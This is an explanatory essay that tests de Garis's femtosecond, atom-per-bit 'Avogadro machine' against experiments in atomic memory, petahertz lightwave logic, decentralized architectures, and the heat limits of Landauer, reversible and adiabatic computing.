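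Achal, Rashidi and colleagues (2018) at the University of Alberta reported a sturdier bit in *Lithography for robust and editable atomic-scale silicon devices and memories*. They started with a silicon surface on which every silicon atom carried a hydrogen atom. To write a 1, they used a voltage pulse from the tip to knock off one hydrogen atom, leaving a "dangling bond" that represents the 1. To erase it, they brought the tip close and put a hydrogen atom back. They stored the theme tune of a Mario video game in 192 bits, which took 250 seconds to write. The density was 1.70 bits per square nanometre, more than twice that of the Delft memory.

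Achal and colleagues calculate that, with silicon's barrier of about 1.46 eV, a dangling bond would stay in place for more than 500 years at room temperature. They watched the memory for only 72 hours, at 4.5 kelvin, but other experiments had already found that dangling bonds survive at temperatures near 500 kelvin. The larger danger is that a dangling bond could react with stray molecules, so the memory needs a very good vacuum.

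The same laboratory later used one of these reactions to erase a bit. A hydrogen molecule readily attaches to two adjacent dangling bonds and fills both, but it does not attach to an isolated one. In *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019), Achal, Rashidi and colleagues made a second dangling bond next to the one that stored the bit, and a molecule from the surrounding hydrogen gas filled both. Another pattern of eight bits was unchanged after six days in the low-pressure gas.

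### Bits stored in magnetism

A holmium atom acts as a tiny magnet. When it sits directly above an oxygen atom on a thin film of magnesium oxide, its surroundings keep the magnet pointing either up or down. *Reading and Writing Single-Atom Magnets* (Natterer, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers at IBM used these two directions as a bit.

The experimenters read the bit with a magnetised STM tip, since the current changes by up to 4 per cent with the atom's magnetic direction. Reading below about 65 millivolts left the atom undisturbed for hours. Above 150 millivolts, roughly one electron in a billion flipped it, so they wrote the bit by applying pulses until the atom pointed the right way. They then built a memory of two holmium atoms and set it to all four combinations of 0 and 1. They read this memory with a nearby iron atom, which responds at a radio frequency that shifts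 with the magnetic fields of the two bits. Neither bit flipped by itself in several hours at 1.2 kelvin.

In *Thermal and magnetic field stability of holmium single atom magnets*, Natterer, Donati and colleagues (2017) measured how much heat the atoms could withstand. At 35 kelvin, in a magnetic field of 8 tesla, the atoms kept their magnetic direction for many minutes. At 45 kelvin, atoms pointing against the field kept their direction for about a minute on average. Above 50 kelvin, the atoms moved to a different place on the surface and no longer worked as bits, so a memory that works at higher temperatures needs a surface that holds its atoms more firmly. *Single Atom Magnets on Thermally Stable Adsorption Sites* (2026) investigates common salt as such a surface, with dysprosium as the magnetic atom.

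The holmium bits can hold their direction without a strong magnetic field, at least when very cold. Forrester and colleagues pulled the tip away at 4.7 kelvin, which left almost no field at the atom, and the direction stayed the same in more than 90 per cent of trials. They could also reverse the atom by slowly changing the field, which lets the magnet tunnel from one direction to the other, but this worked only about half the time.

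In November 2025, Adachi, Ueda and colleagues at the University of Tokyo reported a way to read and write holmium atoms with force instead of current, in *Force-Based Reading and Writing of Individual Single-Atom Magnets*. They attached a cobalt-coated tip to a tiny vibrating rod. The magnetic force between the tip and the atom changes the rod's frequency, which reveals the atom's magnetic direction. To write, they push the tip closer. They think this shifts the atom slightly sideways, to a position where the surface no longer keeps it from flipping. The atom then flips back and forth at random until they withdraw the tip. If they push too far, the atom slides to the neighbouring site, from which it rarely returns, and the bit is lost.

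Adachi and colleagues hope that writing without a current will give off less heat. They worked at 4.5 kelvin in a field of 3 tesla, so any power saved at the atom would be tiny compared with what the refrigerator uses.

The nucleus of an atom can be magnetic too, and its magnetism is much weaker and better shielded. Vennema, Mier and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear magnetic resonance on a single atom with a local probe*, controlled the nucleus of one titanium atom, which has six magnetic states, at 0.4 kelvin. They sent two radio signals through an STM tip, one to change the state of the nucleus and one to read it through the atom's electrons. The nucleus responded to the tip directly, though the team had expected it not to. "According to our simple understanding, this should not really happen," the group's leader, Sander Otte, says in AZoQuantum's *New Quantum Storage Breakthrough Achieved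 by Manipulating Nuclear Spin Directly* (2026).

A nuclear bit lasts for seconds because it hardly interacts with its surroundings, which also makes it difficult to read and write. Unlike the other bits, it has no energy barrier protecting it, since neighbouring states differ by only about 2 x 10^-7 eV, far below kT even at 0.4 kelvin. So far the team has shifted how often the nucleus occupies each state, but has not written a chosen state and read it back, as a memory must.

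### One electron at room temperature

In July 2026, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai stored a bit with a single electron at room temperature, the closest of these results to a practical chip. Their device is a kind of flash memory, the type used in phones. A flash cell traps electrons in an insulated layer beside a transistor, and the trapped charge changes the voltage that turns the transistor on. By comparison, an advanced DRAM chip uses about 200,000 electrons for each bit (Shi 2026, *Chinese chip stores data with a single electron, breaking AI memory bottleneck*).

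Memory chips use many electrons per bit because one electron normally has too small an effect to detect. If a device has capacitance C, adding one electron of charge e changes its voltage by e/C, so a smaller capacitance gives a larger signal. Jiang (2026) writes in *“一电子、一比特”，单电子存储器来了！* ("One electron, one bit") that a silicon device in 1997 produced a change of only 55 millivolts and held its electron for about five seconds.

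The Fudan team made the transistor's current-carrying parts from a single sheet of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, and moved the metal contacts away to reduce stray capacitance. At 27 °C, each added electron shifted the voltage by about half a volt. The stored states stayed stable throughout a 5,000-second test (nearly an hour and a half), which is far short of the ten years people expect flash memory to hold data.

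Jiang reports that the team plans prototype chips with ten million bits or more and hopes for commercial use in three to five years. So far the team has only individual devices. The active part of each is about 20 nanometres long, so although the bit is one electron, the device contains a very large number of atoms.

### How many atoms a bit really takes

An atom can hold a bit only because of the atoms around it. The surface under a holmium atom creates the barrier between its up and down states, and the barrier disappears if the atom moves to the wrong site. Bits also need space between them. Bennewitz and colleagues found that two extra atoms on their silicon tracks almost never occupy the closest pair of sites, so bits packed that tightly would disturb each other. They therefore gave each bit a patch of 20 surface atoms.

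In his 1959 lecture, Feynman allowed each bit a cube of 5 x 5 x 5 atoms and estimated that all the books in the world would then fit in a speck about a tenth of a millimetre wide. DNA uses fewer atoms per bit than this, storing two bits in each base pair.

| Memory | Atoms per bit | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| de Garis's Avogadro machine | 1 | the atom holding the bit |
| Alberta dangling bonds | 8 | four surface silicon atoms and their hydrogen sites |
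| silicon atoms on gold tracks | 20 | one patch of the surface |
| DNA | 32 | both strands, without the surrounding water |
| Feynman's proposal | 125 | the bit and the space around it |
| Delft memory, if stacked | about 500 | layers 5 nanometres apart |
| recent hard disk | about 200,000 | the magnetic film only |
| Fudan single-electron memory | about 400,000 | a cube 20 nanometres wide |
| recent flash chip | about 30 million | the layers of memory cells only |

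The last three counts are rough estimates. They assume a hard disk with 2 terabits per square inch, a Fudan device as wide and deep as it is long, and a flash chip with 30 gigabits per square millimetre in a stack 15 micrometres thick.

The counts for the two silicon surfaces are too low, because they leave out the crystal underneath and the equipment that reads the bits. A single STM tip contains far more atoms than the whole Delft memory. One tip can read many bits, but only one at a time. Kalff and colleagues think that faster electronics could read a million bits a second. At that speed, one tip would need about 30 billion years to read 10^24 bits.

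More tips would help, and engineers had built an array of 1,024 by 2000. But its tips were 92 micrometres apart, so each had to cover an area with room for billions of atomic bits. Bennewitz and colleagues also point out that smaller bits give weaker signals, which take longer to tell apart from noise. The switching itself need not be slow. *Nonvolatile single-ion memory with picosecond switching* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a memory based on a single ion that switches in trillionths of a second.

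Making the surfaces, like reading them, is slow because the STM works on one atom at a time. *EUV-induced hydrogen desorption as a step towards large-scale silicon quantum device patterning* calls STM patterning a significant bottleneck and explores removing the hydrogen with extreme ultraviolet light instead.

### From a surface to a solid block

De Garis needs a solid block of memory, but the surface experiments cannot simply be repeated in three dimensions, because the tip reaches its atoms through the empty space above them. A dangling bond exists only because the crystal ends at the surface, and a second layer of silicon placed on top would bond with it and destroy the bit. Chlorine atoms slide easily across copper because nothing lies over them.

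Magnetic atoms packed closely together would have trouble storing independent bits. In pure holmium, the atoms interact so strongly that below about 130 kelvin their magnetic moments settle into a shared spiral pattern, so each atom's direction can't be set freely. Spacing the atoms out among non-magnetic ones would weaken the interaction, but then not every atom would hold a bit.

A block with a bit on every atom would also have no atoms left for wires. The atoms might instead pass bits from neighbour to neighbour, as in the spread-out design de Garis proposed with Batty and Ce. Each atom would then have to serve as memory, wire and logic gate at once, and no experiment has shown an atom doing all three.

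Three-dimensional memory is possible when each bit has more room. Flash manufacturers already stack hundreds of layers of memory cells and run vertical channels through them, using tens of millions of atoms per bit. DNA stores data far more densely, and living cells read it without wires. Enzymes travel to the right stretch, open the two strands and copy about 60 letters a second in the bacterium *E. coli*. This works because DNA is flexible and floats in water, which leaves the enzymes room to move.

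Kalff and colleagues suggest stacking sheets of atomic memory 5 nanometres apart, and calculate that a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide could then hold the contents of the US Library of Congress. At the Alberta density, an Avogadro machine's 10^24 bits would need about 0.6 square kilometres of silicon, which would take up about three litres if stacked this way. The extra atoms alone would therefore do little harm to de Garis's argument, because a factor of several hundred hardly matters to it. The harder problem is that an STM tip cannot work inside a 5-nanometre gap. Each layer would need its own built-in circuits to find, read and write single atoms, and nobody has built such circuits even for one layer.

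## Switching in a femtosecond

De Garis assumes that an atom can change its bit 10^15 times a second. A modern processor runs at about five billion clock cycles a second, so 200,000 of these changes would fit into one cycle. Experimenters have used laser light to turn a current off in less than a femtosecond, but nobody has connected such switches into a circuit that works at that rate.

### The energy of a fast step

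Small parts can move quickly because they have little mass and little distance to cover. An electron with an energy of 1 eV travels about 0.6 nanometres in a femtosecond, the width of two or three atoms. Atoms are thousands of times heavier, and an atom in a solid takes at least about ten femtoseconds to vibrate once. The Delft and Alberta memories store bits by moving atoms, so they cannot switch in one femtosecond. A switch that fast has to move electrons, not atoms.

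The idea of such a switch is older than de Garis's book. Down To Earth's *Fast option* (1996) reported that Michael Wasielewski and his colleagues at the Argonne National Laboratory had used two laser pulses to push an electron through a single molecule, and that the change took femtoseconds.

The Margolus-Levitin bound gives the least energy that a one-femtosecond step needs:

E ≥ πħ / 2t = (3.14 x 6.6 x 10^-16 eV s) / (2 x 10^-15 s) ≈ 1 eV

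A computer that passes through a long series of states needs twice as much, about 2 eV. A femtosecond bit would therefore work with energies close to those of the chemical bonds in its own material. Steps ten times faster would need 10 to 20 eV, enough to remove an electron from most atoms, so De Garis's figure is near the fastest that a machine made of ordinary matter could switch.

The switch must contain this energy but does not have to lose it. A spinning flywheel, for example, loses very little of its energy on each turn. An Avogadro machine would also have to lose very little energy at each step, because the heat would destroy it if every atom lost 1 eV per step.

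### How light drives electrons

A transistor in a processor switches when a voltage, delivered through a wire, builds up on one of its parts. *Multi-petahertz electron interference in Cr:Al2O3 solid-state material* puts the limit of this method at about a terahertz, or 10^12 cycles a second. Light can drive faster switching because its electric field reverses direction about every 1.3 femtoseconds in the near-infrared. A strong enough light wave can push the electrons in a solid directly. Engineers call this approach lightwave or petahertz electronics, after the petahertz, which is 10^15 cycles a second.

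The pulses that drive these switches last only two or three cycles. In a longer pulse, an equal push to the left follows each push to the right, and the electrons end up roughly where they started. In a very short pulse, the strongest push may have no equal in the opposite direction, so the pulse leaves a net current. Experimenters choose the direction of this current by adjusting the carrier-envelope phase, which is how far the peaks of the wave are shifted from the middle of the pulse.

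Boolakee, Heide and colleagues (2022), in *Light-field control of real and virtual charge carriers*, used the phase to make a logic gate. They placed a strip of graphene between two gold electrodes and designed the gate around two 6-femtosecond pulses. Pulse A hits the middle of the strip and makes the electrons there drift towards an electrode, and they keep drifting after the pulse ends. Pulse B hits the place where the graphene meets the gold and shakes the electrons back and forth, and the gold captures some of them. The phases of the two pulses are the gate's inputs, and the sum of the two currents is its output.

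| Input A | Input B | Current (picoamperes) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | -4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | -6 | 0 |

The team counted any current above 2 picoamperes as a 1. This makes the device a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NOR gates.

The gate worked at room temperature in a vacuum, but its output was very weak. The laser produced 80 million pulses a second, so a current of 4 picoamperes is less than half an electron for each pair of pulses. This is too little to read from a single operation, so the team averaged each measurement over seven seconds, or about 560 million repetitions. In their simulations, the current from pulse A took about 100 femtoseconds to die away, much longer than the pulse lasted.

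### The Arizona phototransistor

*Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene* (Sennary, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster change and a far larger current. The group, led by the University of Arizona, used a transistor in which electrons tunnel from graphene into silicon. It produces more than a thousand times as much current for the same light as earlier graphene devices, so it needs less intense light. It also works in ordinary air.

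The group split each 6.5-femtosecond laser pulse in two, delayed one half by moving a pair of mirrors, and measured the average current at each delay. When they changed the delay by 0.63 femtoseconds, the current fell from 29 nanoamperes to less than 1.

The 630-attosecond figure follows from the wavelength of the light. One cycle of the group's 750-nanometre light lasts 2.5 femtoseconds, and the wave falls from its peak to zero in a quarter of a cycle, or 0.63 femtoseconds. The experiment thus indicates that the current can keep up with a light wave. The group's stated speed of 1.6 petahertz is just one divided by 630 attoseconds. The light itself oscillates at 0.4 petahertz, and the laser fired only 20,000 times a second. The current detector took milliseconds to respond, so each reading averaged many pulses.

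Interference between the two halves of the pulse could produce a similar result. As the delay changes, the overlapping light waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so even a slow light detector would show a current that rises and falls with every cycle. To reduce this effect, Sennary and colleagues crossed the beams at a small angle. When they replaced the transistor with a power meter, the power varied by about 10 per cent, so they attribute roughly that share of the current's variation to interference. But a power meter collects the whole beam and could miss stronger interference in one part of it. In their simulation, the current nearly vanished when they removed tunnelling but survived when they removed the absorption of light. This supports their explanation, although the model simplifies the junction with silicon.

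Sennary and colleagues also demonstrated several logic gates. For the XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, they used the laser and an external voltage as the two inputs. These produced 600-nanoampere currents in opposite directions, which cancelled when both inputs were on. This gate uses the slower part of the light-driven current and cannot run faster than the laser fires. Their "petahertz" NOT gate uses the fast part, but its input is the delay between the pulses, which the experimenters change by moving mirrors.

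The publicity went well beyond these results. The conference abstract *Attosecond quantum current switching* (Sennary, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes the device as ready for "immediate integration" into the development of faster transistors and optical computers. *Arizona developing first petahertz-speed phototransistor* (2025), an Optics.org article, promises a route to computers "millions of times faster". It also states that the laser switches off and on every 638 attoseconds, but the pulses were 50 millionths of a second apart.

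### From one transition to a clock rate

A transistor in an ordinary chip changes state in a few trillionths of a second, but a clock cycle lasts about 200 trillionths because a signal has to pass through a chain of gates and wires before the next cycle begins. With the same ratio of cycle time to switching time, femtosecond switches would support a clock of perhaps 10 or 20 terahertz. That would be thousands of times faster than today's processors but 50 to 100 times slower than de Garis's atoms switch.

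Light-driven currents also seem to have a maximum speed. *The speed limit of optoelectronics* (Ossiander, Golyari et al., 2022) estimates it at about one petahertz. A faster signal needs a shorter pulse, which contains a wider range of photon energies and so spreads the electrons over several energy bands. Electrons in neighbouring bands can move in opposite directions, which makes the current hard to control. The Arizona experiment does not break this limit, because its light oscillates at only 0.4 petahertz. De Garis's 10^15 switches a second would be right at the limit.

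Outside computing, researchers have used light-driven currents to measure the phase of laser pulses and, more recently, to control a laser. Hanus, Pietrzak and colleagues (2026), in *Carrier-envelope phase stabilization with a petahertz optical chip*, sent 14-femtosecond pulses through a tiny gap between gold electrodes. The current across the gap depends on the phase of the light, and they used it to correct the laser whenever the phase drifted. The remaining error was about four times as large as with the usual optical method, but the chip is much simpler and leaves the beam available for other experiments. Its electronics could follow at most about a million changes per second.

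| Device | Laser pulse | Repetitions a second |
|---|---|---|
| de Garis's atomic switch | not specified | 10^15 |
| modern processor | none | about 5 x 10^9 |
| graphene-gold gate | 6 fs | 8 x 10^7 |
| laser-control chip | 14 fs | 2.5 x 10^7 |
| Arizona phototransistor | 6.5 fs | 2 x 10^4 |

The lasers keep the repetition rates low, and better lasers could raise them. But pulses that last six femtoseconds would overlap if they arrived every femtosecond. Boolakee and colleagues suggest replacing separate pulses with a train of light waves in which successive cycles carry the inputs. Nobody has built a gate that works this way, so experiments have shown a femtosecond transition but not a femtosecond clock.

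### What a computer needs besides a fast switch

A transistor amplifies its signal by using a small voltage to control a larger current from the power supply. Each transistor gate therefore restores a weakened signal and can drive several other gates. The graphene-gold gate's inputs are the phases of laser pulses, and its output is a current of a few picoamperes. That current cannot set the phase of another laser pulse, so the gate cannot drive another gate of the same kind.

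Gates with light as both input and output might avoid this mismatch. But light beams normally pass through each other unaffected, so an all-optical switch needs a material in which one beam changes how another travels. Such effects are usually weak unless the light is intense. Sennary and colleagues cite all-optical switches that take 10 femtoseconds in polystyrene and less than 30 femtoseconds in gallium phosphide. In 2022, researchers at the California Institute of Technology reported a lithium niobate switch that took about 46 femtoseconds and used pulses of about 80 femtojoules (8 x 10^-14 joule). That is very little energy for an optical switch, but about 800 times what a modern transistor uses per operation.

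Rupprecht, Neumark and Leone (2025), in *All-optical logic gates for extreme ultraviolet switching via attosecond four-wave mixing*, simulated a full set of logic gates in helium gas. The inputs are the phases of two infrared pulses. The output is a beam of extreme ultraviolet light, 3.6 to 10.4 times as bright for a 1 as for a 0. But such ultraviolet pulses are generally too weak to switch anything, so one gate's output could not operate the next gate.

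Directed logic avoids the problem by keeping the inputs electrical. Electrical signals set a group of optical switches, and light then passes through them all to produce the answer. *A Theory of Nested Cascading in Directed Logic* (2026) analyses a method for making larger circuits by replacing one switch with a whole circuit that does the same job. The light crosses the circuit quickly, but the circuit can accept new inputs only as fast as the electronics supply them.

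A computer also has to store results for later use. *Photonic sequential logic circuits for stateful intelligence* (2026) describes an optical latch, a circuit that keeps its output at 0 or 1 until a new signal changes it. A partly electronic feedback loop maintains this output, so the latch cannot switch faster than its electronics.

In *Compact Circuit Models for Nanoantenna-Based Lightwave Electronics*, Bechhofer, Ritzkowsky and colleagues (2026) suggest that future work could build a faster memory from tiny gold antennas. One light pulse would knock electrons off an antenna and leave a charge that represents the bit, and a weaker pulse would read it. Further pulses could pass the charge along a row of antennas until slow electronics read the whole row at once. Their main result is a set of equations that lets engineers simulate antennas and wires in 36 seconds instead of 10 hours. They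 checked the optical part of the model against a more detailed simulation but know of no experiment that could test the part that describes moving charge.

Their simulations also show that wires limit how quickly switches can exchange signals. A signal on a gold wire 50 nanometres wide travels at 35 per cent of the speed of light and fades along the way. In a simulated circuit with two antennas joined by wires less than two micrometres long, the signal reached the second antenna about 20 femtoseconds after the first one responded. Switches would therefore have to be much closer together to exchange signals every femtosecond. In *Perspective on petahertz electronics and attosecond nanoscopy*, Schoetz, Wang and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude that devices must be only a few nanometres in size to use the full speed of petahertz switches.

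Light is hard to deliver to parts that small. A lens cannot focus 750-nanometre light to a spot much narrower than 400 nanometres, and a cube of silicon that wide contains about three billion atoms. Metal structures can concentrate the field into a smaller space, and simulations by Boolakee and colleagues suggest that their currents would still flow in a graphene strip 21 nanometres long. But strong fields heat the metal, and Schoetz and colleagues expect heat damage to be one of the main obstacles.

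The laser is another difficulty. Hanus and colleagues' chip received 10 nanojoules per pulse, a hundred million times the energy a transistor uses for an operation. At 10^15 pulses a second, the laser would send ten megawatts of light through a spot a few micrometres wide. Most of the light passes through the chip, so one beam might serve many switches. Other experiments have produced phase-dependent currents with picojoule pulses, which would reduce the power to kilowatts, still far too much for a microscopic part. Longer wavelengths can drive a current with a weaker field, but they take longer to rise and fall, which slows the switch. The lasers in these experiments are separate pieces of laboratory equipment, though Hanus and colleagues hope that their work will lead to lasers on chips.

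### A computer without a centre

Before anyone had built a petahertz gate, De Garis and Batty (2004) argued in *The evolution of robust, reversible, nano-scale, femtosecond-switching circuits* that such circuits would have to tolerate faults, because nobody could make 10^24 parts perfectly. They also wanted the circuits to be as reversible as possible, to limit heat, and to rely on local connections, because signals cannot travel far in a femtosecond. They proposed breeding such circuits by simulated evolution and reported some early results.

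The 2005 paper "Femtocomputing" applied the same reasoning to the program. De Garis and colleagues wanted to spread both the instructions and the circuits that execute them throughout the block, because light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond.

This part of the plan is sound. A ball of diamond 0.3 micrometres in radius contains about 20 billion atoms. If signals travel only as fast as in Bechhofer and colleagues' gold wires, they can reach about 900 million atoms in a femtosecond. Even if each logic device took a thousand atoms, that would be enough for nearly a million devices, hundreds of times as many as the first microprocessor had. Computer scientists have also studied machines without a centre for decades. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell repeatedly updates itself based on its neighbours' states, and some very simple automata can carry out any computation.

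An Avogadro machine made of diamond would be about two centimetres wide, so a signal travelling at the speed of light would take about 60,000 steps to cross it. The machine could work well for simulating the weather, because each patch of air mostly affects the patches next to it. But a calculation in which every operation depends on the one before would leave nearly all of the machine idle.

A simulated brain, which is what de Garis wanted, would work despite the delay. Neurons signal in thousandths of a second, while light crosses the block in 60 trillionths of a second. The delay would matter only if the simulation ran more than about ten million times faster than a real brain.

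A machine without a centre is harder to program. No central clock could synchronise the whole block, so each region would have to wait for signals from its neighbours. If every region followed the same rule, the machine could copy that rule from neighbour to neighbour, but different instructions for each region would take far longer to write and load. De Garis and colleagues also considered evolutionary computing, in which engineers try many random variations and keep the best. This removes the need to write every instruction, but someone still has to measure how well each variation works, and the readout in today's petahertz experiments is very slow. *Evolution in Materio* describes a similar approach, in which researchers "program" liquid crystals to process signals, and calls itself "somewhat speculative".

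The larger gap in the plan is the switch. De Garis and colleagues describe how to organise the computing material, "whatever form it takes", but not what it is made of or how it gets its energy. The petahertz switches in laboratories get their energy from an outside laser, whose light could not reach the inside of a solid block. A sheet of graphene absorbs about 2.3 per cent of the light that hits it, so a stack of 30 sheets, about 10 nanometres thick, would absorb half. The switches deep inside an Avogadro machine would have to get energy from neighbouring parts and pass it on within a femtosecond, and no experiment has shown a switch that can do this.

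## Heat and reversible computing

If an Avogadro machine erased its bits at the speed de Garis wants, it would vaporise in under a trillionth of a second. He proposes reversible computing, which can avoid the heat of erasure. Reversible circuits still give off heat from other causes, though, and that heat rises with speed.

### The heat of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it held before. Landauer's limit is the least heat this can release, and a single gas molecule in a box shows where it comes from. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half of the box and 1 when it is in the right half. Someone who doesn't know which half it is in can still set the bit to 0 by slowly pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume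 it can move in. Pushing against this pressure from the full volume down to half of it takes work:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which stays the same, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, the heat is 2.9 x 10^-21 joule, or about 0.018 eV. The limit applies to every kind of bit because erasure reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy under the second law of thermodynamics.

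In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit by storing a bit in the position of a microscopic glass bead, which a laser held in one of two places. As they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released fell towards kT ln 2. Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, points out that the equipment controlling the bead used vastly more energy than kT ln 2.

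Logic gates that lose information must also release heat. An AND gate with random inputs takes in two bits of information but outputs only 0.81 bits on average. It loses the other 1.19 bits, so it must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

For an Avogadro machine that erases every bit at every step, the total is

10^24 bits x 10^15 erasures a second x 2.9 x 10^-21 joule ≈ 3 x 10^18 watts

This is about 16 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. After about 400 steps, each atom in a diamond machine would have received enough energy to break all its bonds. Even if the machine erased each bit only once a second, it would give off 2.9 kilowatts of heat, as much as an electric kettle.

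Cooling the machine lowers kT but doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. An ideal refrigerator has to release both the machine's heat and the energy used to pump that heat into the room, and the total for each erased bit is still at least kT ln 2 at room temperature.

The switching energy of CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit in today's chips, is about a million times this limit, according to Thornton (2026) in *RENESIS*.

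### Logic that can run backwards

The Fredkin gate, named after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, is a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged and controls the other two. If it is 0, they also pass through unchanged, and if it is 1, they swap places. Passing the outputs through a second Fredkin gate restores the original inputs.

A Fredkin gate can do the work of an AND gate if its third input is always 0.

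| Inputs (A, B, 0) | Outputs | A AND B (third output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Each combination of the Fredkin gate's three inputs produces a different combination of outputs, so the outputs preserve all the information in the inputs. Engineers can build any logic circuit from Fredkin gates and a supply of fixed 0s and 1s. Quantum computers also use reversible gates.

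However, the gate produces two bits besides the answer. A long program would fill the memory with these extra bits, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer concluded from this that reversible computing was a dead end.

His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer runs the program forward, keeping the intermediate results, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blank bits. Copying the answer erases nothing, because the blank memory held only known 0s. To add 3 and 5, for example, the computer works out 8, copies it, and then undoes the addition. It ends up with the 3, the 5 and the copied 8. If it then erases the 3 and the 5, it must give off heat for those few bits, but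 not for every step of the calculation.

Running the program backwards doubles the time, and the computer needs enough memory to record every step. In 1989, Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The computer saves its state at checkpoints. After reaching a later checkpoint, it uncomputes earlier ones to free their memory.

Suppose a program has a million steps. With the 1973 method, the computer takes two million steps and stores up to a million records. With the 1989 method, it can group the steps into blocks of ten, those blocks into larger blocks of ten, and so on for six levels. At each level it runs ten blocks forward and nine backwards, so the whole run takes 19^6, or about 47 million, steps. But it never needs more than 55 checkpoints, each a copy of the program's working memory.

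These overheads barely weaken de Garis's argument, since a factor of 50 hardly matters when the claimed advantage is 10^18 or more. But he wrongly assumes that avoiding erasure removes all the heat. The computer still has to move charge or matter to change its bits, and that movement produces heat.

### Heat from moving charge

The input of a transistor and the wire leading to it store charge, so they act as a capacitor with capacitance C. An ordinary circuit charges this capacitor by connecting it directly to a supply at a fixed voltage V. The supply delivers an energy of CV². Half of this becomes heat in the wire and the transistor during charging, and the other half becomes heat when the circuit later drains the capacitor. Charging through a different resistance changes the charging time but not the energy lost.

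Adiabatic switching reduces the loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the capacitor's voltage can keep up. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16 nm FinFET*, give a short derivation. If the voltage rises steadily over a time T, a charge of CV flows in that time, which is a current of I = CV/T. This current heats a resistance R at a rate of I²R, so the total heat is

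I²RT = (RC/T) CV²

The supply then lowers its voltage just as gradually, and the charge flows back into it. The formula holds only when T is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the capacitor takes to charge when connected directly to a fixed voltage. If T is 100 times RC, charging releases 1 per cent of CV² as heat, compared with 50 per cent in an ordinary circuit.

Designers must also avoid switching a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or off while a current flows through it. Either mistake wastes energy, and running the circuit more slowly does not reduce the loss.

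Reversible logic is useful in adiabatic circuits even when they dissipate far more energy than the Landauer limit. To return a charge to the supply, a circuit has to open the correct path, which depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the circuit has lost the information it used to compute the bit, it cannot open that path, and the charge's energy is lost as heat. Thornton therefore argues that erasing a bit in these circuits dissipates a full CV², not kT ln 2.

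He writes the heat from each cycle of a real adiabatic circuit as the sum of three terms:

E(T) ≈ (RC/T) CV² + E_fixed + P_leak T

The second term is the fixed loss from imperfect switching. The third comes from current that leaks through transistors even when they are off, and it grows as the cycle gets longer. Slowing the circuit therefore saves energy only until the first and third terms are equal.

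The power supply also loses energy. It has to generate the changing voltages and take back the charge, usually with several staggered voltage ramps so that each stage of logic can pass its result to the next. Most adiabatic designs also send every signal on two wires, one carrying the opposite value, which roughly doubles the number of devices. One wire of each pair has to charge in every cycle, even if the bit stays the same. An ordinary circuit uses switching energy only when a bit changes, so the adiabatic circuit has to recover a good part of its energy just to use no more than an ordinary one.

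### Speed against heat

Halving the time per step doubles both the first term of Thornton's formula and the number of steps the circuit takes each second, so its power rises fourfold.

In *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, Merkle, Freitas and Allis (2025) describe a transistor of 7,694 carbon and hydrogen atoms, which nobody has built. Its RC time constant is about 100 femtoseconds, so it could switch about 10^13 times a second, and each switch would release about 10^-18 joule. They estimate that 10^18 of these transistors, with their wiring, would fit in a computer the size of a sugar cube. At full speed, the computer would give off 10^13 watts, or the energy of the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds, and they write that cooling would be challenging.

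They propose running the cube a million times more slowly, which would cut its power by a factor of a trillion, to 10 watts. The cube would still switch 10^25 times a second, the same rate that the essay on Merkle's website forecasts for a desktop computer. Each switch would release only 10^-24 joule of heat, nearly 3,000 times less than the room-temperature Landauer limit, so the cube would have to use reversible logic. The heat estimate leaves out leakage, which would have to be extremely small. Each transistor's share of the 10 watts is 10^-17 watt, so a leak of about 60 electrons a second through each transistor at one volt would double the machine's heat.

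The main argument for reversible chips in AI rests on the same relationship between speed and heat. AI programs can divide much of their work among many processors, so designers can use more chips and run each one more slowly. Twice as many chips at half the speed do the same total work with half the power. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated precisely how the heat of a reversible computer depends on its speed. She co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company trying to make such chips.

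The relationship also limits the solid computers de Garis wants to build. In a block twice as wide, each device can give off only half as much power, so it has to run about 1.4 times more slowly. The larger block has eight times as many devices, so it does about 5.7 times as much work. An ordinary computer would gain only a factor of four, because its heat per step does not fall as it slows down, and a computer that gave off no heat would gain a factor of eight. Reversible logic thus makes large solid computers more practical, but their parts still have to slow down as the computers grow.

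De Garis instead assumes femtosecond steps in a machine of any size. If an Avogadro machine making 10^39 switches a second may give off one kilowatt, each switch may release only 10^-36 joule. A femtosecond switch needs about 1 eV by the Margolus-Levitin bound, so it could lose only six parts in 10^18 of its energy. It would have to keep most of that energy for about 10^17 steps, or nearly three minutes, whereas the simulated current in the graphene gate faded in about 100 femtoseconds.

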